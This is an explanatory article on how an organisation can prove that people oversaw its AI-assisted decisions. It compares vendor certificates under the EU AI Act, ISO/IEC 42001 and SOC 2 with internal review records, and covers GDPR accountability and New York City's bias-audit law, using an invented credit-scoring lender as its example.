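# Proving That an Organisation's Use of AI Was Overseen: Vendor Certificates and Internal Records

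## What has to be shown, and who has to show it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise an AI system while it is in use and have the ability and authority to disregard, change or stop what it does. Banks, insurers, employers and public bodies use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, insurance, a job interview or a benefit. In many of these settings, the law expects a person to review the system's output before the organisation makes a decision, and a regulator may ask it to prove that someone did.

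Organisations usually rely on one of two kinds of evidence. A vendor certificate is a statement by the system's supplier, or by a body the supplier pays, that the product or the supplier's management meets some standard. Internal records are kept by the organisation itself and include the event log, which the system writes automatically as it runs, and the review record, which holds what a human reviewer saw and decided in a particular case, and the reasons they gave. Certificates and internal records are often filed together, so it is easy to forget that they concern the conduct of different companies.

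### Provider and deployer

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as the AI component of a surgical robot. Others serve sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications. The Act divides the duties for each system mainly between its provider and its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider, or "vendor" in everyday language, as whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

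In an invented example, a lender buys a credit-scoring system from a vendor. The vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses, so both companies have duties. The system makes 12,000 recommendations a month on loan applications, and four of the lender's employees review them. Each reviewer has 3,000 recommendations a month, or 150 on each of twenty working days. In an eight-hour day with no breaks and no other work, that leaves a little over three minutes for each applicant.

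The legislators created two sets of duties for one system because some risks come from how its makers design it and others from how people use it, as they explain in a passage of the preamble reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 93* page. Deployers know the context and the people affected, and can spot risks that the developers did not foresee. In the example, the vendor decides whether the screen shows reasons for a score and whether a reviewer can reject it, but not whether the reviewer has three minutes or thirty, or whether a manager complains when rejections pile up. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) likewise says that a provider can make oversight possible, but the deployer controls much of what makes it work, including the reviewers' training and how the organisation measures their productivity.

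A lender that puts its own brand on the vendor's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes a provider, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains. The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system. Under the Act as amended in 2026, the vendor must still hand over adequate technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender that rebrands a scoring tool for marketing reasons may therefore take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

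The lender cannot avoid the heavier rules for high-risk systems by arguing that four employees look at every recommendation and the system only advises. The European Commission rejected this argument in draft guidelines of May 2026, quoted by Data Protection Report, which state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's reasoning is that a person in the process does not change the system's purpose or the area in which it operates. The rules for high-risk systems require human oversight, so having it can hardly exempt a system from them.

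### Four claims

Suppose a regulator asks the lender whether people oversaw the credit-scoring system in March, and the lender says yes. The answer could mean any of four things.

1. The system can be overseen: the vendor built it so that a person can understand its output, reject it and stop it. The vendor's technical documents and certificates could bear on this claim, since they concern the product.
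2. The organisation assigned capable people to oversee it. The lender's own records of appointments, training and decision-making authority could bear on this claim, and the vendor's papers could not, because the vendor did not choose the staff.
3. A person reviewed this particular decision. Only evidence from the case itself could bear on this claim, which in practice means the review record, with the event log to corroborate it.
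4. The review was able to catch errors. Evidence of how reviewers perform across many cases could bear on this claim, for instance a test in which the lender slips known wrong recommendations into the queue and counts how many the reviewers find.

One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. The vendor may have built a good override button for a lender that trained nobody to use it. The lender may have appointed four experienced credit officers who, in a busy week, let a batch of applications through unopened. A reviewer may have opened every file, looked at the score and agreed with it every time. The lender can then truthfully say that a person reviewed each decision, but it has no reason to think that the review would have caught a mistake. Conversely, reviewers who are very good at catching planted errors may never have seen the application of the one person who has complained.

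Evidence for one claim can be mistaken for evidence of another. Someone reading quickly may take a certificate about the product's design as a statement about what the lender's staff did, or a column of approvals as proof that the staff were paying attention. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's discussion platform Futurium, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from demonstrating what it looked like at a specific decision point. A name and a time stamp document that oversight occurred, but they don't show what the reviewer had on the screen or whether there was any real chance to intervene. DLA Piper describes how a reviewer with little time, information or practical authority becomes "an evidentiary label rather than a meaningful safeguard".

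The AI Act itself deals unevenly with the four claims. Article 14, on human oversight, is mainly about design. On the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the duty is to build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it runs;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
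- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. So the provider can meet part of its duty by specifying what the lender's staff should do. The lender controls whether they do it, and under Article 26 it must assign the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

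Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), states in a non-binding guide that the ability of people to intervene in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, and that oversight can also take the form of monitoring the system's operation or deciding when to use it. The word "effectively" in Article 14 and its mention of automation bias suggest that reviewers should catch errors, but the article doesn't oblige anyone to measure how many they catch.

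The lender more likely has people look at all 12,000 recommendations because of data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates decisions that an organisation makes by automated means alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender that wants to keep its loan decisions outside that article needs a human involved in each one. According to DLA Piper's summary, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has consistently stressed that this involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. It therefore matters a good deal for a refused applicant whether a person reviewed that particular application and whether the review was meaningful.

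### The burden of proof

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the accountability principle, the "controller" is responsible for complying with the regulation's basic principles and must be able to demonstrate that it complies. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, which in the example is the lender. In many legal disputes, by contrast, the side that alleges a breach has to prove it. According to the EDPB's *Accountability* page, accountability in practice means documenting data protection practices and choices. *The accountability principle*, from Greece's Hellenic Data Protection Authority, describes a shift in the burden of proof from supervisory authorities to organisations, which must be able to show compliance at any time, without waiting for the authority to make specific enquiries.

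This makes missing records a problem for the organisation. Suppose the lender's four employees carefully reviewed every application in March but wrote nothing down. If the regulator had to prove that the reviews were a sham, the lack of records would protect the lender. Under the accountability principle, the lender has to show that the reviews were real, and it has no records to do so. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project on data protection, goes further in its guidelines, which interpret any failure or refusal to show compliance as itself a breach of the GDPR.

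A missing document does not necessarily make an organisation's data processing unlawful. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2023), in case C-60/22, concerned an electronic asylum file that a German authority had sent to a court. The authority had no proper register of its processing activities and no arrangement settling who was jointly responsible for the data. According to the law firm HÄRTING's *Good things come in threes*, the Court ruled that these failings did not by themselves breach the accountability principle or make the processing "unlawful" in the sense that gives a person the right to have data erased or restricted. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 May 2023, C-60/22, Bundesrepublik Deutschland (BAMF)* points out that a regulator can still fine an organisation for failing to keep the register.

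The lender should probably take only limited comfort from this. A register of processing activities describes in general terms what an organisation does with data, and the organisation can often establish the same facts in some other way. But a review record may be the only evidence of what happened to a particular application. Where the legal position depends on whether a person really took part in the decision, as it does under Article 22, a lender without that record may have nothing else to support its case.

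The accountability principle also makes the lender responsible for demonstrating that its own processing complies, and buying a certified product does not move that duty to the vendor. The vendor's documents may form part of the demonstration, and how large a part depends on which of the four claims the regulator is asking about.

### Which rules apply, and from when

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were behind schedule. Most of these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according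 to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

Some high-risk systems will remain outside the Act even after the later dates. If a system is already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act will apply to those who supply and use it only once its design changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model reached the EU market before that date. If the vendor first sold its scoring system there in 2026 and has not changed the design since, the lender could buy a copy in 2028 and still fall outside the new duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. For other systems, the length of the exemption will depend on what regulators treat as a significant change, which is hard to settle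 for software that vendors update often.

The lender is still regulated in December 2026. The GDPR already applies in full, and the amended AI Act confirms that data protection law continues to govern the personal data involved. Financial and insurance rules also apply already, and the AI Act relies on them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a financial institution that follows the internal governance rules of EU financial services law will count as having met the Act's duty to monitor the system, and it must keep the system's logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. DLA Piper notes that banks and insurers are used to documenting their controls, escalation procedures and supervision of outside suppliers. Under these existing rules, a supervisor can already ask what the lender's four employees did in March, without waiting for December 2027.

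## What a vendor certificate examines

Suppose the lender answers the supervisor's question about March by sending a folder from its vendor. The folder holds an EU declaration of conformity for the credit-scoring system, a certificate for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and an auditor's SOC 2 report. Different people produced these documents under different rules, and none of them had to visit the lender. In December 2026 a real folder would probably lack the declaration, because the duty to draw one up for a credit-scoring system starts only in December 2027.

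### The EU conformity assessment

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The requirements cover risk management, training and testing data, technical documentation, event logs, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For human oversight, the assessor must decide whether people can effectively oversee the system, as Article 14 requires.

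In practice the assessor mostly reads the technical documentation. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up text of the amended Act. Article 11 requires the provider to write the documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and make it clear enough for an authority to judge compliance from it. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the provider's own assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

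For most uses on the Act's list, the provider does the assessment itself, under a procedure that Annex VI calls "internal control". It checks that its quality management system (its written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation it has written to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that its design and development process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

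William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, sets out the areas the list covers: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Credit scoring falls under essential services, and the sorting of job applications under employment. For every area except biometrics, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, a procedure that does not involve a notified body, the independent organisation that a state designates to carry out such assessments. The 2026 amendments did not change this rule; in Article 43, they replaced only the paragraph on AI in regulated products. So when the lender's vendor announces that its scoring tool has "passed" its EU conformity assessment, it is reporting the result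 of an assessment it carried out itself.

The provider still assumes legal responsibility for compliance when it draws up the declaration, and an authority can later require it to demonstrate that the system conforms. Until an authority does so, the only people who have judged the oversight features may be colleagues of those who built them. Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other areas, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

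Vendors of biometric systems can already face an outside examination. A vendor that has fully applied the relevant official standards may either assess the system itself, under internal control, or have an outside assessor, called a notified body, examine it. The vendor must use a notified body if no such standards or Commission specifications exist, or if it has applied only part of a standard. It may generally choose the notified body, but the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

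Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can demand more evidence, and it carries out its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It then issues a certificate, which for systems on the Act's list lasts at most four years before a reassessment. During that time it audits the provider periodically and can visit where the provider designs, develops and tests the system. This examination is much more thorough than internal control, but the only premises it covers are the provider's.

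AI in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, goes through the assessment procedure in the product's own legislation, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it follows official standards. The recitals to the European Union's amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), confirm that a high-risk AI component does not by itself remove this option. To use it, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

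All these assessments take place before the first sale, so the lender's vendor may have completed its assessment years before a loan officer opens a particular file. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change it did not plan for in the original assessment that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A vendor that wrote monthly retraining into its documentation in December 2027 could perhaps retrain its scoring model thirty times by the middle of 2030 without a new assessment.

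The evidence about performance comes from tests on data that the vendor selects, not from a sample of real loan decisions. Article 10 requires those data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting in which customers will use the system. A careful vendor might also give twenty loan officers some bad recommendations and count how many they reject. Article 14 does not require such a test, though it is hard to see how a vendor could know without one that people can "effectively" oversee its system.

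The process ends with the EU declaration of conformity. Under Annex V, the provider identifies the system, declares on its sole responsibility that the system conforms to the Act, and names any standards and any notified body it relied on. The provider signs and dates the declaration and keeps it available to authorities for ten years. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. The lender could easily read too much into that statement. The provider can answer for how it built the system, but whether a loan decision counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what the lender's reviewers do with the score.

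The provider also puts the CE marking on the system, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters CE. A credit-scoring system assessed through internal control carries only the letters, so the lender can quickly see that no notified body examined it.

### Oversight measures that the vendor leaves to its customer

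Article 14(3) lets a provider divide the oversight measures between its product and its customer. The lender's vendor might build a screen that shows the main reasons for each score, with a button to reject the score. It might leave the lender to train the reviewers, limit how many files each handles and have a colleague check every refusal of a large loan.

The vendor passes these tasks on through the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires it to supply with the system. The instructions must describe the human oversight measures, including any technical features that help deployers interpret the output. They must also state the accuracy the vendor found in testing and the known circumstances that could reduce it. Where relevant, they explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the event logs. The information must be complete, correct and clear, so merely telling deployers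 to "ensure appropriate human oversight" would fulfil this duty poorly.

Suppose the vendor's instructions limit each reviewer to 40 files a day, because reviewers in its trials began to miss errors beyond that number, but the lender gives each reviewer 150. The vendor may still have complied fully with Article 14, since it identified a suitable measure and told the lender about it. Its declaration remains accurate, although the limit has protected none of the lender's applicants. The vendor's paperwork may even count against the lender, because the lender had instructions on file that showed what it should have done.

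A vendor that has built nearly every oversight measure into its product and one that has left nearly all of them to customers can sign declarations with the same wording, because each declares only that its system meets the requirements. The lender has to read the instructions for use to find out how much of the oversight work the vendor has left to its customers.

### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

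The Act describes its requirements in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to make them specific. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after a standard is published, the Commission reviews it for compatibility with the Act and then lists it in the Official Journal of the European Union. The presumption begins only with that listing.

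The standards are late. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. European Parliament Research reports that the organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes their decision in October 2025 to speed up the work. If national members respond favourably to a draft at the consultation stage, known as the enquiry, the organisations can skip the formal vote. They then hold over comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a vendor may follow a first edition with known problems.

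One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole route. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission listed it. The standard changes rather little for oversight, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it with the words "This standard changes everything". It describes how a provider should run its quality management system, the subject of Article 17. A vendor that follows it fully gains no presumption that a reviewer can understand or reject its system's output.

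Even the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 does give has an odd legal basis. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which include human oversight and accuracy, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 amendments added a passage that refers to a presumption for both sections, and the Commission's decision to list EN 18286 suggests that it sees no obstacle to the presumption.

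All the other standards the Commission requested were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. A draft on event logging followed on 28 May and is due to be published as a standard on 30 May 2027, according to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, the logging standard would appear in the Official Journal around the start of September 2027, three months before the rules for credit scoring begin to apply.

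A vendor's advertised claim to follow "European AI standards" can be true and still have no effect under Article 40. The European AI standards committee has 18 published standards and 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. The published documents listed there include one on the competence of professional AI ethicists. A lender should therefore ask which standard the vendor means and whether the Commission has listed it.

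Late standards affect vendors differently. The credit-scoring vendor uses internal control whether or not standards exist. Without them, Article 17 requires it to set out its own means of meeting the requirements, so its declaration could rest on its own reading of "effectively overseen". A face-recognition vendor with no standards to apply would have to go to a notified body, and a manufacturer of regulated products could not avoid outside assessment by applying standards. The Commission can issue its own specifications under Article 41 if the standards organisations fail to deliver.

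The system of notified bodies is also behind schedule. William Fry concludes that the machinery needed to enforce the high-risk rules is not yet in place across the EU. Under certain conditions, the EU's amending regulation lets bodies that states have already designated under product laws assess AI in the products those laws cover for 18 months from 27 July 2026. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This does not delay the lender's vendor, because no notified body has to assess its product.

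### Management-system certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. To meet the standard, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, choose controls to deal with them, audit itself and have its top management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation may leave some out if it can justify doing so, and it records its choices in a "statement of applicability".

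The vendor hires a certification body to check all this. Auditors first read the documents to see whether the vendor is ready. They then interview staff and look at records to see whether people follow the procedures. If the vendor passes, the certification body issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and its auditors return at least once a year for a shorter visit. The auditors check only a sample at each stage. At a vendor with thirty AI systems, they might examine the risk assessments for four, and the credit-scoring system may not be one of them.

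The certificate is usually a page or two long. In it, the certification body attests that the vendor's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 within a stated scope, which may be the whole company or a single office or product line. A lender should compare that scope with the product it bought. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, forbids a certified company to put the certification mark on a product or use it in a way that suggests the product is certified. An advertisement for an "ISO 42001-certified credit score" misdescribes the audit, which assessed the vendor's management system.

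The auditors also don't decide whether a particular recommendation was right. A vendor's procedures might require its designers to consider human oversight for every product. The designers could hold the meeting, write the minutes and conclude that a small "reject" link at the bottom of the screen is enough. An auditor could then find that the vendor followed its procedure, even if reviewers at the lender never notice the link. A vendor that has to write down its reasoning and show it to outsiders is presumably less likely to make such a choice, so the certificate gives the lender some reason for confidence. But the lender is still inferring that the product is good from the vendor's good habits, and nobody has checked whether that inference is correct.

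Certification bodies must meet standards too. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1, including what auditors must know about AI and how the certification body works out the time an audit needs. A national accreditation body can check the certification body against these rules. Companies had been obtaining ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for over a year before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so it is worth checking a certificate's date and the accreditation of the body that issued it. Auditors still examine the vendor's procedures, though better-qualified auditors make it more likely that the vendor really follows them.

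An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also gives the vendor no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard the Commission had listed by October 2026. The two standards are easy to confuse because both concern AI management. EN 18286 was written for the duties that Article 17 places on providers, while ISO/IEC 42001 is open to any organisation that develops or uses AI, including the lender. If the lender obtained its own certificate, the auditors would examine the lender's procedures, possibly including how it trains its reviewers, but that would not be a vendor certificate.

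### Assurance reports

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants devised the SOC 2 report for companies that provide services to other companies, such as a vendor that runs its scoring system in the cloud. The vendor's management describes the service and its controls, which are measures meant to make the service work as it should. An independent accounting firm hired by the vendor examines the description and the controls and gives an opinion.

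The accountants measure the controls against published criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to include the others. Processing integrity comes closest to the lender's concerns because it covers whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time. But a system could do well in this category while applying a badly designed scoring model, if it applied the model to every application promptly and without losing data.

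There are two types of SOC 2 report. Suppose the vendor has a rule that two engineers must approve every change to the scoring model before release. For a Type I report, the accountants assess whether the rule was suitably designed on one date, say 31 March, meaning that it would keep unapproved changes out if the engineers followed it. For a Type II report, they also test its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked in practice over a period, often between three and twelve months. If the vendor released 80 changes in that time, the accountants might pick 25 and check each for two approvals.

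If two of the 25 changes lacked an approval, the report would list them as exceptions next to a description of the test. The accountants may still give a favourable overall opinion if they judge the exceptions too minor to affect it. The lender therefore learns more from the test results than from the opinion, and can learn much more from them than from an ISO certificate, which shows only that the vendor passed.

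A Type II report covers only the days within its period, so a report whose period ended in December does not cover the following March. Vendors often cover the later months with a letter in which their own managers state that nothing important has changed, but the accountants have not tested that statement. The vendor may also exclude the controls of its own suppliers, such as a cloud company, from the examination, in which case the lender would need a separate report on them.

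The part of the report most relevant to human oversight is a list of "complementary user entity controls". The vendor designs its service assuming that customers, or "user entities", will do some tasks themselves, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave or checking the data they send. The report lists these tasks because the vendor's controls cannot achieve their purpose without them. The accountants state that they have not examined whether any customer carries them out.

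A scoring vendor could well put human review on this list, for example by assuming that a qualified employee of the customer considers each recommendation before acting on it. A lender that filed the report as evidence of oversight would then be filing a document that makes the lender responsible for that oversight. Article 14(3) divides the work in a similar way. In both cases the vendor writes down what the customer has to do, and the examination does not check whether the customer did it.

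### What the certificates can support

The folder can support only one of the four claims the lender might make about March, namely that the system can be overseen. The EU conformity assessment is directly relevant to this claim because Article 14 is among the requirements. How much weight the assessment deserves depends on who carried it out. For credit scoring that is the vendor, and the main reason to believe the assessment is that the vendor is legally responsible for it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate supports the claim indirectly. It suggests that the vendor has an orderly way of thinking about matters such as oversight, but perhaps not that it thought well about this product.

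A SOC 2 report can help support the narrower claim that the lender used a version the vendor had approved and that nobody had tampered with its event logs, if the accountants tested the relevant controls over a period that includes March. A Type I report shows only that the vendor had suitable controls in place on a particular day.

The other claims concern the lender's conduct: that it assigned capable people, that one of them reviewed a particular application, and that their review could catch errors. If the lender had dismissed all four reviewers on 1 March and followed the system's recommendation for every applicant, the vendor, the certification body and the accountants would have had no reason to change their declarations.

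## When a vendor certificate counts in law for the organisation using the system

A law can give a document more weight than its contents would otherwise justify. The AI Act's presumption of conformity does this for a vendor that follows a listed standard. The lender would like a similar rule for itself, requiring the supervisor to accept the vendor's folder as proof that people had properly overseen the system in March. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR contains such a rule. Some American laws give outside documents more weight, but not as proof that a person reviewed a decision.

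### The deployer's duties under the AI Act

From 2 December 2027, the lender will have duties of its own under Article 26. According to the European Commission's page on the article, it must:

- take technical and organisational measures to make sure that its staff use the system as the vendor's instructions describe;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
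- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may pose a risk even when staff follow the instructions;
- cooperate with the authorities.

A vendor certificate proves little on any of these points. The vendor can prove that it wrote instructions, but not that the lender's staff followed them. It doesn't know who the four reviewers are. Its accuracy tests are much less relevant if loan officers type applicants' monthly income into a field meant for annual income. Article 26(3) also leaves the lender free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the vendor's oversight measures. The lender decides how many reviewers to employ, so only the lender can explain why four were enough.

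The presumption of conformity does not fill this gap, because it covers product requirements, not what deployers do. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 26 is in Section 3 of the chapter, so the 2026 passage that mentions a presumption for that section could eventually lead to a standard for deployers. Even then, the lender would presumably have to follow that standard itself. The vendor's compliance with a product standard would not show whether anyone at the lender had read the instructions.

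Under Article 27, a lender must assess how a credit-scoring system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. In similar cases, the lender may rely on an impact assessment that the vendor has already made. The vendor could usefully describe the kinds of applicants its model tends to score inaccurately. But the assessment must also describe the lender's own processes and how it carries out the oversight measures. If the lender later cuts its reviewers from four to two, it must update the assessment. An assessment made before first use describes planned oversight, so it cannot show what the reviewers later did.

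Under Article 26(5), banks and some other financial firms meet their monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. These rules cover matters such as who is responsible for a risk and how problems reach senior management. A bank that relies on this provision therefore has to show a different set of internal arrangements, and the vendor's declaration of conformity does not count towards this.

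The concession is also limited to the monitoring duty, so the bank must still follow the vendor's instructions and assign capable reviewers. It probably also has to suspend a risky system and report serious incidents, because the article describes these as further steps, though the wording is open to argument. A lender not subject to such governance rules does not get the concession.

Many organisations seem to overestimate how far a vendor's documents meet their own legal obligations. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. Few could have produced, within a week, an internal record of how they used each high-risk system, because they had assumed that the vendor's documentation covered their own processes. Some offered an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. A dozen clients of one consultant are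 not a representative sample, and a consultant has a commercial reason to find gaps. Sharma's legal point, that the vendor's certifications are no substitute for the deployer's own evidence, still follows from the text of Article 26.

### Certification under the GDPR

The GDPR gives legal effect only to certificates issued under Article 42. A data protection authority or an accredited certification body can certify that specific data processing complies with the regulation, using criteria that an authority or the EDPB has approved. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report do not qualify, because the auditors used other criteria. The lender can still show them to an authority as ordinary evidence.

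If the lender obtains an Article 42 certificate for its own loan processing, Article 24(3) allows it to use the certificate as one element in demonstrating compliance. The authority will consider the certificate alongside the other evidence, and may find the review records more informative.

If the authority finds an infringement, it considers eleven factors in deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. One of them, under Article 83(2)(j), is adherence to an approved certification scheme. Another is whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. That factor could count against a lender that obtained a certificate for a careful review procedure and then told its staff to approve everything, since the lender plainly knew what it was supposed to do.

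Under Article 42(4), certification reduces neither the controller's responsibility for complying with the regulation nor the authority's powers. If nobody at a certified lender opened a file in March, the lender has the same difficulty under Article 22 as an uncertified lender would.

A certificate that the vendor holds helps the lender even less. If the vendor runs the scoring system in the cloud and processes applicants' data on the lender's behalf, the GDPR requires the lender to choose a vendor that offers sufficient guarantees of proper processing. Article 28(5) allows the vendor's certification to count as part of the evidence for those guarantees. The certificate therefore helps the lender justify its choice of vendor, but not its handling of an application.

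### New York City's bias audits

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, gives much more weight to a document that a vendor can supply. The law applies to software that substantially helps an employer choose among candidates for a job or promotion, for instance by scoring their applications. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8.

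The vendor can arrange this audit for all its customers at once. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms this in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), but adds that employers remain responsible for making sure that an audit took place. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either company, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

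The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* add conditions about the data:

- The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning data from employers' actual use of the tool.
- An employer may rely on an audit based on other employers' data only if it gave the auditor its own data too, or has never used the tool.
- An employer may rely on an audit based on test data only if there are too few historical data for a statistically significant result. The published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where they came from.

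An employer using a tool for the first time can thus rely entirely on other companies' experience. An employer that has used it for three years and has plenty of data must contribute those data or commission an audit of its own use, and cannot use test data instead. These conditions are better designed than anything in the vendor's folder at the lender, because an audit that covers existing customers must include some evidence of what happened when they used the product.

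However, the audit measures the tool's results, so whether the employer may rely on it does not depend on recruiters opening applications. The law requires no action if the results look bad. A completed audit also does not protect the employer from a discrimination claim, because federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Human involvement matters mainly in deciding whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and only one need an audit, because the other's recruiters give more weight to interviews. A New York employer can therefore avoid the audit by overstating its recruiters' role, but the lender cannot avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules that way.

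For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to job applicants from 13 (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and others may have put the audit where applicants would not find it. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

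Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which US regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. The researchers suggest this may be because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with a worse result has a good reason not to publish it, because the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost much more.

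The city did little to find out who was hiding results. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the December 2025 audit.

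A technology company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some of the audit's figures. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. It received only two complaints in the whole period. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city, staff directed only three correctly. The department has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

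Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 require employers to give notice of AI use and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer could offer a vendor's bias audit as evidence about the tool, but would still have to give its own notices and answer for its own decisions.

### Defences and presumptions in Texas and Colorado

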